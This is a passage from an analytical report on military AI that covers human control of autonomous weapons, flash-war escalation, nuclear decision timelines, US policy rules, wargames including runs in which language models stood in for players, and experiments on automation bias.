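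Such a rule also depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse. Suppose the president thinks that shooting down an airliner would be four times as bad as letting a missile through. If *p* is the chance that a contact is hostile, firing is the better choice when *p* is greater than 4 × (1 − *p*), or above 80%. With the classifiers described earlier, a contact that two independent systems flag has a 78% chance of being hostile if one contact in a hundred is hostile. If one in ten is hostile, as in a war, that chance rises to 98%. A crew can't do this calculation in a minute, so the rule will probably be something simpler, such as "fire on two flags", which assumes that enough contacts will be hostile to put *p* above 80%.

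### Approval, veto and prior delegation

People can control a weapon in roughly three ways. They can approve each attack before it happens. They can supervise a machine that will attack unless they stop it. Or they can delegate in advance, by setting limits, switching the machine on and letting it attack whatever falls within them. The Pentagon's nearest terms for these are, in order, semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons. Academics often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

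| | Approval of each attack | Supervision with a veto | Prior delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires | The weapon fires |
| What the leader learns | The request, if there is time to pass it up; otherwise the result | Usually the result, though a long engagement may leave time for a report | The result, perhaps first from the adversary |
| What the leader can stop | Any attack that nobody has yet approved | Later attacks, and the present one if word reaches the supervisor in time | Weapons still on the ground, and any still in radio contact |

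The human in the first two columns is almost always an operator or a local commander. In a one-minute engagement, the president has no part in the decision under any of the three arrangements, so we can't infer much about political control from a promise of "human control".

A leader also can't tell from the equipment which arrangement is in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", with a veto, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator had to approve each attack. If the difference lies in settings and procedure, a commander under pressure might be able to switch from one arrangement to the other overnight. The leader would want to know about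 that change as much as about the movement of a squadron.

How useful a veto is depends on how much time the supervisor has to use it. If ten missiles arrive in the same minute, one supervisor has six seconds to decide on each. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry about targeting software from a hearing in Washington in September.

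More time and a human decision don't guarantee the right answer either. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the author's experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one place. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where they are less likely to misidentify a target. By that reasoning, a leader could safely delegate more to a ship's missile defences than to a drone searching a town.

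Prior delegation is also difficult because the facts can change after permission is given. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original permission lets the drones hunt for single tanks nearby. A pilot could ask the commander or guess what the commander would want, but the drones will follow whatever their programmers wrote for that case, if the programmers anticipated it.

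### An automated blockade of Cuba

A leader might delegate decisions by choice, to convince an adversary that a threat is real, and not only because there is too little time. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later oversaw Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, explored this idea in *When Speed Kills* (2019) by imagining an automated version of the 1962 blockade of Cuba.

In such a blockade, uncrewed ships would patrol the line with instructions to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed it. Kennedy's threat would become more credible, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could no longer hope that Kennedy would lose his nerve at the last moment. But Kennedy would lose the discretion he used during the real blockade. On 25 October he let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through, since a tanker was unlikely to be carrying missiles. An automated ship would have made that exception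 only if someone had written it into the software.

Whether automation raises or lowers the risk of shooting depends on how much of the risk of a crossing comes from accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a Soviet ship crosses the line, and that Kennedy would order his navy to fire in half of those cases. The risk of shooting is then 10%. Automated ships always fire, and that certainty deters every captain who would have crossed on purpose. It cannot deter accidental crossings, for example by a ship that has lost radio contact. If accidents make up 5 of the original 20 percentage points, automation halves the risk of shooting, to 5%. If they make up 15, the risk rises to 15%.

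Khrushchev would also have to believe that the ships had no off switch. Soviet crews couldn't see the ships' software, and Kennedy would have good reason to claim he couldn't intervene while secretly keeping the ability to. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues more generally that secrecy and the opacity of AI make such capabilities hard to signal. She adds that deterrence needs reassurance as well as a threat, because an adversary who expects punishment anyway has no reason to comply. If Khrushchev had doubted that Kennedy could call off the machines once the Soviet ships turned around, the blockade would have given him less reason to back down.

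There is little sign that leaders want to bind themselves in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz himself notes that many predictions of AI-driven escalation do not account for how strongly leaders prefer to keep control over whether a conflict grows. The thought experiment is most useful as a warning about smaller commitments of the same kind, such as a president publicly announcing that a ship's defences are in automatic mode.

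### Flash war

The blockade involves automation on only one side. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, worries about what happens when both sides have it. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which machines react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation.

His analogy is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an automated program was selling a very large number of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of share prices. Other programs reacted to the falling price, and to each other, by selling too. US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. No trader intended a crash. The slide in the main futures market ended after trading paused automatically for five seconds.

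Regulators now use circuit breakers to halt trading in a stock whose price moves too fast. Battlefields have no such device, according to an article published by CNAS (2018), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, and no institution can halt both armies as an exchange halts trading.

The analogy is imperfect because missiles are much slower than trades, but a flash war would only have to escalate faster than leaders could consult. Suppose a battery on side A fires one missile by mistake. Both sides have programmed their systems to answer any attack with twice as many missiles, and each answer takes two minutes. Side B fires 2, A fires 4, B fires 8, A fires 16, and after ten minutes B fires 32. By the time either president has finished a first call, the two sides have launched 63 missiles. If the rule had been to answer with the same number, the total would be 6.

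The disaster in this example grows so large because of a rule that people wrote beforehand, so a different rule could limit it. Suppose A's machines must stop after firing four missiles and wait for permission to fire more. A fires 1, B fires 2, A fires its remaining 3, B fires 6, and the exchange stops at 12 after six minutes. One side can therefore install a circuit breaker without the other's agreement. But its machines must then hold fire while six missiles are on the way. Few commanders would accept that for weapons that defend their own troops, though they might for weapons that strike back at launchers.

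Sceptics doubt that armed forces would build systems that could start a flash war. Horowitz argues that militaries test their systems, want them to work, and dislike handing full control to machines. Lonergan does not discuss flash wars by name, but her essay gives reasons for and against the idea. Speed can make a threat of punishment more convincing, which should prevent some wars. It can also undermine reassurance if nobody can stop the punishment once it begins. She thinks the triggers and patterns of AI-driven escalation still need research.

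Both positions rest on reasoning, since no war has yet begun this way. The sceptics' case is strongest for policy made deliberately in peacetime. It is weaker when a force is losing ships to faster opponents, because its commanders would have a pressing reason to loosen the limits. Scharre's fear also seems better founded in cyberspace, where attacks and replies can take seconds and US rules on autonomous weapons do not apply.

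### Control from the capital or at the front

Writers on military command have made two opposite predictions about who will make decisions. Some expect networks to let leaders control tactics directly, because a general or a president can now see what a patrol sees. Others expect speed and jammed communications to push decisions down to junior commanders and machines. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) contrasts the "tactical general", a senior officer who directs small units, with the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose choices have consequences far beyond the battlefield.

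The OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop in the title is the American military theorist John Boyd's description of decision-making. The article argues that Boyd cared more about orientation, which means making sense of what one observes using experience, culture and new information, than about speed, although people usually cite the loop as a reason to be faster than the enemy. Sensors speed up observation and automated weapons speed up action, but a leader's understanding of what an adversary is trying to do is much harder to speed up. The article also argues that confining automation to the tactical level will do little to contain its strategic effects. In the airfield crisis, for example, the drone that crosses the border would be a tactical system.

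Neither centralising nor delegating fully solves the problem. The article takes the reason from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents. When parts of a system interact in unexpected ways, which makes it complex, people on the spot usually understand a fault best and should handle it. But in a tightly coupled system, where one failure quickly causes the next, someone at the centre should respond before it spreads. A battle between automated forces could be both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow doubted that delegation would help in that case, because local staff can't foresee the effects of their actions elsewhere. People at the centre can't foresee them either, and have even less time.

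Which prediction comes true probably depends on the crisis. When targets are few, communications links work and there are hours to decide, leaders can intervene in details and often do, as the complaints about White House staff and their video links showed. In a war between major powers, Chinese and Russian doctrine calls for attacking those links. Expecting jamming may be enough to shift decisions to lower levels, because an enemy can stop a weapon that needs radio approval from being used by cutting the radio link. Commanders therefore have a reason to delegate before the war starts. Just Security cites Russia's V2U attack drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says can find and strike targets without radio contact.

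Machines also allow a mixture of the two. Officials in the capital could write precise limits and load them into thousands of weapons, with no staffs in between to interpret them. Control would be highly centralised when officials wrote the limits and wholly decentralised when the weapons fired. A president who distrusts the generals might like that, but would lose people who can apply the reasons for a limit to situations its wording doesn't cover. In the airfield crisis, a squadron commander who knew why the president had spared one launcher would hesitate to attack it if it drove from the town to a crowded refugee camp. A drone programmed only with the town's boundary would attack as soon as the launcher crossed it.

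### Minutes for a nuclear decision

A nuclear attack would force a president to make the most serious military decision in the least time. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take 15 minutes or less. With no time to draft a new option, the president would choose from a menu that military planners had prepared long before. Earlier presidents and officials have therefore already made much of the decision through the guidance they gave those planners.

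A president who wants to launch before incoming missiles land has little time to decide. In 1979 officers needed just under six minutes to judge NORAD's warning false. If a similar check takes six minutes, reaching and briefing the president takes five, and sending the order and launching takes seven, those steps take 18 minutes in total. The last two figures are guesses. If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 12 minutes to decide. If they take 15, they land three minutes before the president's forces can launch, even if the president decides instantly.

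American officials have claimed that AI could give a president more time. In Horowitz's account, if software recognised a launch faster, the decision-maker would have more time to think and feel less pressure to act on what might be a false warning. In the budget above, cutting the check from six minutes to two would leave 16 minutes instead of 12, while in the submarine case it would leave one minute.

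Whether that is a gain depends on what happened in the four minutes. In 1979 officers spent them comparing NORAD's display with the radars and satellites. Software that made the same comparison faster would be an improvement, but if it skipped the comparison, the president would have more time to consider a less reliable warning. Horowitz recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 reported a warning of an American attack as a malfunction. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed the warning on.

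Officers may also trust a system too little. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it about right only with experience. While trust is too low, officers might ignore a good system that correctly identifies a false alarm. He thinks a little distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against believing the machine too readily.

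The time pressure comes mainly from the wish to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. A president who is confident that enough submarines would survive to retaliate can wait until the missiles land or the warning proves false. Horowitz therefore predicts that states confident in their ability to strike back will take fewer risks with AI, while those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, will find automation more tempting. AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile launchers, though Horowitz doubts that it will soon track them well enough for a first strike. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help the side that is hiding more, by making deception easier.

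The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a form of prior delegation. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most, it would try to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody replied, pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Such a system can take some pressure off a leader, because retaliation no longer depends on a decision within minutes. But a false detection during a communications failure could be enough to transfer that authority.

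Fast conventional wars could create the same pressure. Horowitz warns that if leaders fear losing before they have time to think, they may adopt launch on warning or delegate nuclear authority in advance. AI elsewhere could therefore leave a state less time for a nuclear decision, even if the state keeps AI entirely out of its nuclear forces.

### What current rules cover

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires a rigorous senior review of proposed autonomous weapons, unless they qualify for an exemption. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous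 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and its surroundings. Prior delegation can meet the requirement if people exercised enough judgement when they set the limits. Allies use similarly open wording, and The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles.

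The directive may soon change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), part of a drive to adopt military AI quickly, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

A US Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would keep the "appropriate levels" standard but define it in more detail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to intervene or shut systems down, and the systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, which NORAD did not do for its computers' false warnings until 1980.

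These rules mainly cover systems that act, and much less those that advise. The Department of Defense directive excludes systems that are not weapons. In the airfield crisis, it would cover a drone that hunted for launchers, but probably not the software that merged the two radar tracks or the tool that ranked the president's options, although either could do more than the drone to bring about a strike. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall, and says the update should settle the question. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* adds that current rules may not deal adequately with rapid escalation between AI systems. In the missile example, reviewers who examined one weapon at a time could approve both sides' batteries without noticing how the two would react to each other.

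Nuclear pledges go somewhat further. Horowitz lists four states that have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States said so in a joint paper in 2022, and China did in an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024. He does not list Russia. None of these statements includes a way for other states to verify it.

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has the most detailed American wording. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to advice, which most rules leave out. The public text of the 2026 White House memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It rescinds a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had given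 agencies much the same instruction as the Review about nuclear decisions. The Senate draft would put a narrower ban into law, forbidding the use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Even under the broad version of the pledge, an officer who reads a machine's assessment aloud to the president counts as a human in the loop for an action that informs the decision. The pledge does not specify whether the officer must have checked the assessment against anything else, or have had time to do so.

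## Wargames with human players

Few leaders, if any, have had to decide during a crisis with another nuclear power whether an AI system may open fire. To see how people might make that decision, researchers have put experienced officials and analysts in wargames. Planners use wargames to look for weaknesses in a course of action, but these researchers mainly studied the players. According to an article in War on the Rocks, players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that may never come up in an interview, so it is worth recording both what they decide and how.

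Three sets of games produced results that seem to conflict, though their designs differ so much that all three results could be true. In a game by the research organisation RAND, fast machines caused an escalation nobody had intended. CSIS found that players behaved much the same whether or not they knew how capable a rival's AI was. In a game by Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, the accuracy of an AI weapon had no detectable effect on the advice players gave about using it.

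### RAND: autonomy as a signal

RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* in 2020. Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues wrote it as a first look at how autonomous systems might affect conventional crises. They drew some of their findings from a wargame.

Players in the game shared control with machines and decided how much autonomy to give them. They chose different levels to signal resolve and commitment. As in Horowitz's imagined blockade of Cuba, such a signal works only if the rival believes it. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation that no player intended.

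RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both could be true if adversaries and allies judge forces by different criteria. An adversary may hesitate to sink a ship with 300 sailors aboard because their deaths would make retaliation more likely, while an ally may care mainly about whether the ship can shoot down missiles. In the airfield crisis, a crewed air-defence battery and an autonomous one might protect the base equally well but deter the neighbour to different degrees. An option paper that listed only "one battery" would omit this difference in deterrence.

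Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, software might treat every launcher movement as preparation for an attack, even when the neighbour was pulling its launchers back to show restraint.

A single game can show that fast machines may escalate a conflict by accident, but not how often they would. Without a second game that uses the same players and slower systems, it also can't show whether the conflict would have escalated anyway. The designers must also decide how the machines behave, and rules that make them reply quickly could cause the escalation on their own. RAND recommended more games at the operational and strategic levels. It also wanted planners to assess, before new systems and new ways of using them are fielded, how far they might escalate a conflict.

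### CSIS: knowing a rival's AI

CSIS complained that warnings about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games rather than tests. In early 2023 it ran two tabletop exercises as an experiment, with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience.

The players acted for Green State, a nuclear power. Its treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival called Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their views of China or Russia. It randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Their packets differed only in the intelligence estimate. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had AI systems, but not how capable they were or how Purple used them. In both rooms, Purple followed a script in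 which it escalated regardless of what the players did.

| Round | What Purple had done | What players chose | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entered a standoff with Orange | Three of 24 options, six each from diplomacy, information, military force and economics | No significant difference in the mix or the severity |
| 2 | Fired about 40 cruise missiles at Orange's airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's battle network to attack | No significant difference in targets or in estimates of nuclear risk |
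| 3 | Struck targets across Orange and Green, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons | The same | No significant difference in targets or nuclear risk, but a stronger conventional response from those who did not know Purple's AI |

Knowledge of Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the overall strategy, meaning that chance alone could plausibly explain any difference between the groups. Both groups combined several kinds of pressure, looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders, and wanted more reconnaissance, even though they worried that Purple's automated warning systems might misread it.

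The discussions suggest some differences in reasoning between the two groups. In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI made ten choices at the mildest of six levels, compared with four in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to detect weak signals. Players who didn't know about the AI preferred moves at the third level, to test how Purple would react. These made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the informed group. Once fighting began, the informed players tended to favour attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down. They were more wary of attacking data centres, which often share a site with civilian power and telecommunications. The other group preferred to destroy weapons. Some of its members feared that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its algorithms of new data and make bad advice worse.

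In the third round, the group that had information about Purple's AI chose limited strikes. The other group chose a harder strike below the nuclear threshold, arguing for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough that the enemy stops. If people do react this way, intelligence about a rival's AI could affect which options a president receives. A staff that can't tell how the other side's machines will respond may recommend a larger strike as a precaution.

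That result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. CSIS reported six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26%. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive player could have changed several votes. CSIS describes the AI in the better-informed group as "known and balanced", so those players may have been calmer because they thought Green's AI was as capable as its rival's.

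The findings of no difference are weak for similar reasons. With 29 players, only a large effect would have stood out. Both groups also faced a rival with AI, so the games can't show whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous, although CSIS counts the results against that view. Testing that view would require a third group facing a rival without AI. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more players, more levels of AI capability and more people from outside the United States.

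The fixed menu is the feature of these games that matters most for how options reach a leader. In the first round, players could choose three of 24 options but could not add their own. No software had drafted, ranked or cut the options, and no player had an AI adviser. The only AI in the games was the enemy's. The games are therefore evidence about how people respond to a rival's AI, but they can't show how a planning tool would change the options people get from their own side.

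### Stanford and Hoover: a commander's request

The Stanford and Hoover game follows a request up the chain of command. The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a set of briefing slides for players, describes a crisis in 2026. An American carrier group is near the Taiwan Strait after a large Chinese military exercise. Chinese fighters are locking their missile systems on to American ships and aircraft. Chinese maritime militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to a destroyer with a mechanical fault, and militiamen have fired light weapons at a helicopter. The American commander has not returned fire. Crews are overworked and unsure how to interpret their rules of engagement.

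The group has a new AI system that has never been used in a crisis. It links the defences of all the group's ships, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. The commander asks for permission to switch it on and for new rules of engagement. Only the president can approve both requests, and he or she wants a recommendation from the deputies committee. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

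The players take the roles of the deputies. Their president has stated ranked aims before asking for options, which seldom happened to the planners Davidson and colleagues interviewed. The head of the Indo-Pacific command also takes part, although combatant commands have no seat on the real committee. A deputy with doubts can therefore question the command directly, which removes one point where information is usually lost.

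The briefing lists a 25–30% gain in combat effectiveness if the system fires by itself, but gives no comparable figure for the risk of escalation. It also gives accuracy as a single number, without separating missed attacks from false alarms. The number of harmless boats the system would mistake for attackers matters a great deal to a president who wants to avoid a war.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on a wargame with 214 participants in 48 teams. The players had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government. Each team was told, at random, that the AI system assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time. Some teams had a crew with extensive training under stress, while others had one with only basic training. Each team then chose from seven orders, ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI pick targets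 and shoot.

By the second move, the president had switched the system on regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer linked to the system fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The game also varied China's reaction. In one version, China called for calm and its boats withdrew. In the other, it claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to control the airspace, while American intelligence reported a secret speech in which Xi Jinping said the time was ripe for reunification. Teams chose their response from a second list, which included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and military attack.

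China's posture affected what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect on their advice. That seems odd, because a system that is wrong 30% of the time is far more dangerous than one that is wrong 1% of the time.

The study may have failed to show an effect of accuracy partly because it had too few teams. If the researchers split them evenly, 24 teams saw each accuracy figure. With groups that small, a standard test has a four-in-five chance of detecting only very large effects, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams choosing automatic fire. It would miss a rise from 40% to 60% about seven times in ten.

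The teams may also have had good reason to give similar advice. Suppose the system judges 300 encounters in three days. At 95–99% accuracy it would get between 3 and 15 of them wrong, and at 70–85% between 45 and 90. Not every error would lead to a shot, but both versions would make errors. A team that thought one wrong shot could start a war might want a person to approve each attack with either version.

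The players' dispositions seem to have mattered too. Of the human teams that chose aggressive orders in the first move, 94% also acted aggressively in the second, compared with 65% of the teams that first chose calming orders. The committee's membership may therefore affect its advice more than a figure on a briefing slide does, although the study did not compare the two directly.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme and is one of Lamparth's co-authors, has seen players disregard technical information in a more worrying way. According to Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, an earlier game gave players on the brink of nuclear war a cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. The instructions warned that its scope and duration were uncertain. Players "wished away the uncertainty" because they saw no other way out, and those who knew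 least about nuclear strategy were the most likely to do this. In the Taiwan game, by contrast, a team could always order the ships to hold fire. Leaders may see a new weapon as more reliable when their other options look hopeless.

### The same request on the Chinese side

Hoover later reversed the roles in a session held in autumn 2025. The players, congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both American parties, acted as vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission and advised Xi Jinping. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, Vox, 4 June 2026) describes the session from a player's point of view.

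The request again comes from a naval commander. American ships are closing in, and the commander wants to switch on an AI hub that coordinates the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub has reached 95% accuracy in tests but has never been in combat. Keating's group recommended using it only if a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the hub malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the people aboard. American politicians demanded revenge, and Chinese intelligence reported that the United States was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

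Every group in the session kept a person in the loop, even as the crisis got worse. This fits Horowitz's view that leaders dislike giving up control. But it is weak evidence about China, because the players were Americans imagining how Chinese leaders think. They also weren't losing ships or facing a superior who might punish them for hesitating.

The accident happened even though the players had insisted on human approval. The exercise is useful for practicing how to manage the aftermath, but it does not explain how the weapon could fire despite that requirement. Fixing a software fault would require different measures from preventing a tired officer from approving whatever the system recommended.

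### Language models in the players' seats

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the American version of the game with three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. All three are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. For each set-up, a model simulated 80 games, usually by generating a discussion among six imagined players and then the team's choices.

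GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly from the human teams' on 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate agreement, because a comparison with only 48 human teams could miss real differences. They also give every action equal weight, even though a single order to fire on Chinese vessels could outweigh agreement on everything else. GPT-3.5 was more likely to give such an order than GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

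GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included the president's priorities than when it didn't. This is surprising because avoiding escalation was one of those priorities, although protecting American lives came first.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the imagined discussions. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them argue. The choices did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. A staff that used one of these models to wargame a course of action would get little of the dissent that makes the exercise worthwhile.

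*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a smaller game that came closer to testing how AI might change the options. In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran an adapted version of the Hoover scenario with two deputies committees, one made up of people and the other played by GPT-4. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

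GPT-4 produced long, structured lists at every turn, while the people concentrated on the few issues they thought most pressing. These lists included plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. This is modest but direct evidence that a model can widen the range of options considered, although the players were no longer under pressure when they said what they would have done. GPT-4 did not answer some of the questions it received, and the organisers did not repeat them because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

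GPT-4 was more cautious than the human committee. It favoured high-level talks and tried to limit any confrontation, while the humans threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait. The China team backed down against the humans, but when it faced GPT-4 it prepared for an invasion by attacking Kinmen and Matsu, small islands held by Taiwan near the Chinese coast. Jaffer and Jones suggest that the model's restraint encouraged the attack. But each version was played only once, the China team was made up of Americans, and it had not been fully separated from the human committee's conversations.

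GPT-4's caution here seems to conflict with the warning from Lamparth and colleagues that models can be more aggressive than people. The way each study used the model may explain part of the difference. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose less aggressive actions when it gave a team's answer directly than when it wrote out a discussion first. Their measure of aggression is also broad, covering 12 of the 14 actions in the second move, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. They call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players with one another. Jaffer and Jones judged aggression from the overall character of each committee's moves, so a model that ordered more intelligence gathering and fewer threats could look aggressive by Lamparth and colleagues' measure and cautious by theirs.

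### Why the conclusions differ

| Game | Where AI came in | Could players change the course of the crisis? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | As autonomous forces that acted during the game | Yes | Speed led to unintended escalation |
| CSIS | As a fact about the rival in an intelligence estimate | No, the rival followed a script | Little difference, apart from stronger conventional strikes when the rival's AI was unknown |
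| Lamparth and colleagues | As a weapon the president could switch on | No, the weapon misfired whatever they advised | China's posture affected choices; accuracy and training had no detected effect |
| Jaffer and Jones | As a committee that proposed responses | Yes, a live team played China | The model suggested steps that people had missed, and acted more cautiously |

RAND's result depends on machines acting faster than people could control. That couldn't happen in the CSIS games, because Purple's next move was written in advance and its algorithms never acted. CSIS's finding that players stayed calm about a rival's AI is evidence of what they intended at the start of a crisis. With fast machines on both sides, the same players might still have ended up in a flash war they didn't intend. The CSIS results therefore don't refute RAND's, and RAND's single game doesn't show that the CSIS players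 were wrong to stay calm.

The Stanford and Hoover game deals with prior delegation. Its teams planned for the coming week, so they didn't have to decide before a missile arrived. The game is therefore a reasonable test of how advisers write the rules, but not of whether the rules work when a crew has a minute to apply them. Because the accident was scripted, every team had to deal with a misfire, which gave the researchers comparable data on the aftermath. It also meant that even careful rules could not prevent the misfire.

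None of these games had a political leader choosing among options that a staff had prepared with an AI tool. The Stanford players advised a president who then ignored their advice, and CSIS gave its players a set list of options. To study how the tool affects options, researchers could give half the teams an AI planning assistant, let all teams develop their own options, and have someone playing the president choose from those each team submitted. They could then count the distinct options that reached the president and record which ones each team had dropped.

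Such a study would be expensive. It would need almost 200 teams to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of teams that sent up, say, a non-military option. With four or five people in each team, as at Stanford, that means well over 800 experienced players. Experiments in which individuals make short decisions with a machine's advice are much cheaper at that scale, but they leave out the committee, the argument and most of the crisis.

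## Experiments on how people use machine advice

In a typical experiment on machine advice, each participant works alone at a screen. Researchers give some participants good advice and others bad advice, and count how many in each group follow it.

Most of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the airfield crisis, an analyst would make an error of commission by accepting the software's wrong label for a missile, and an error of omission by failing to notice the second radar track because the software had dropped it. People can also reject sound advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

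Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification system helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Crews had habitually left the system on its automatic settings. Some researchers count the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion, because the crew overrode correct data, although the ship's display was partly to blame.

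Researchers usually measure reliance by asking a person for an answer, showing them advice and seeing whether they change their answer. A change shows that the advice had influence, but not that the influence was excessive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of these measures, therefore separates simple reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance. Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance only if they know the right answer.

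### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest military experiment of this kind in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

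In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was correct.

People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched to an algorithm's answer depended partly on their background in AI, which the researchers scored from a short quiz and questions about experience and familiarity with AI. The table gives the estimated chance of switching.

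| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak, in the middle | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

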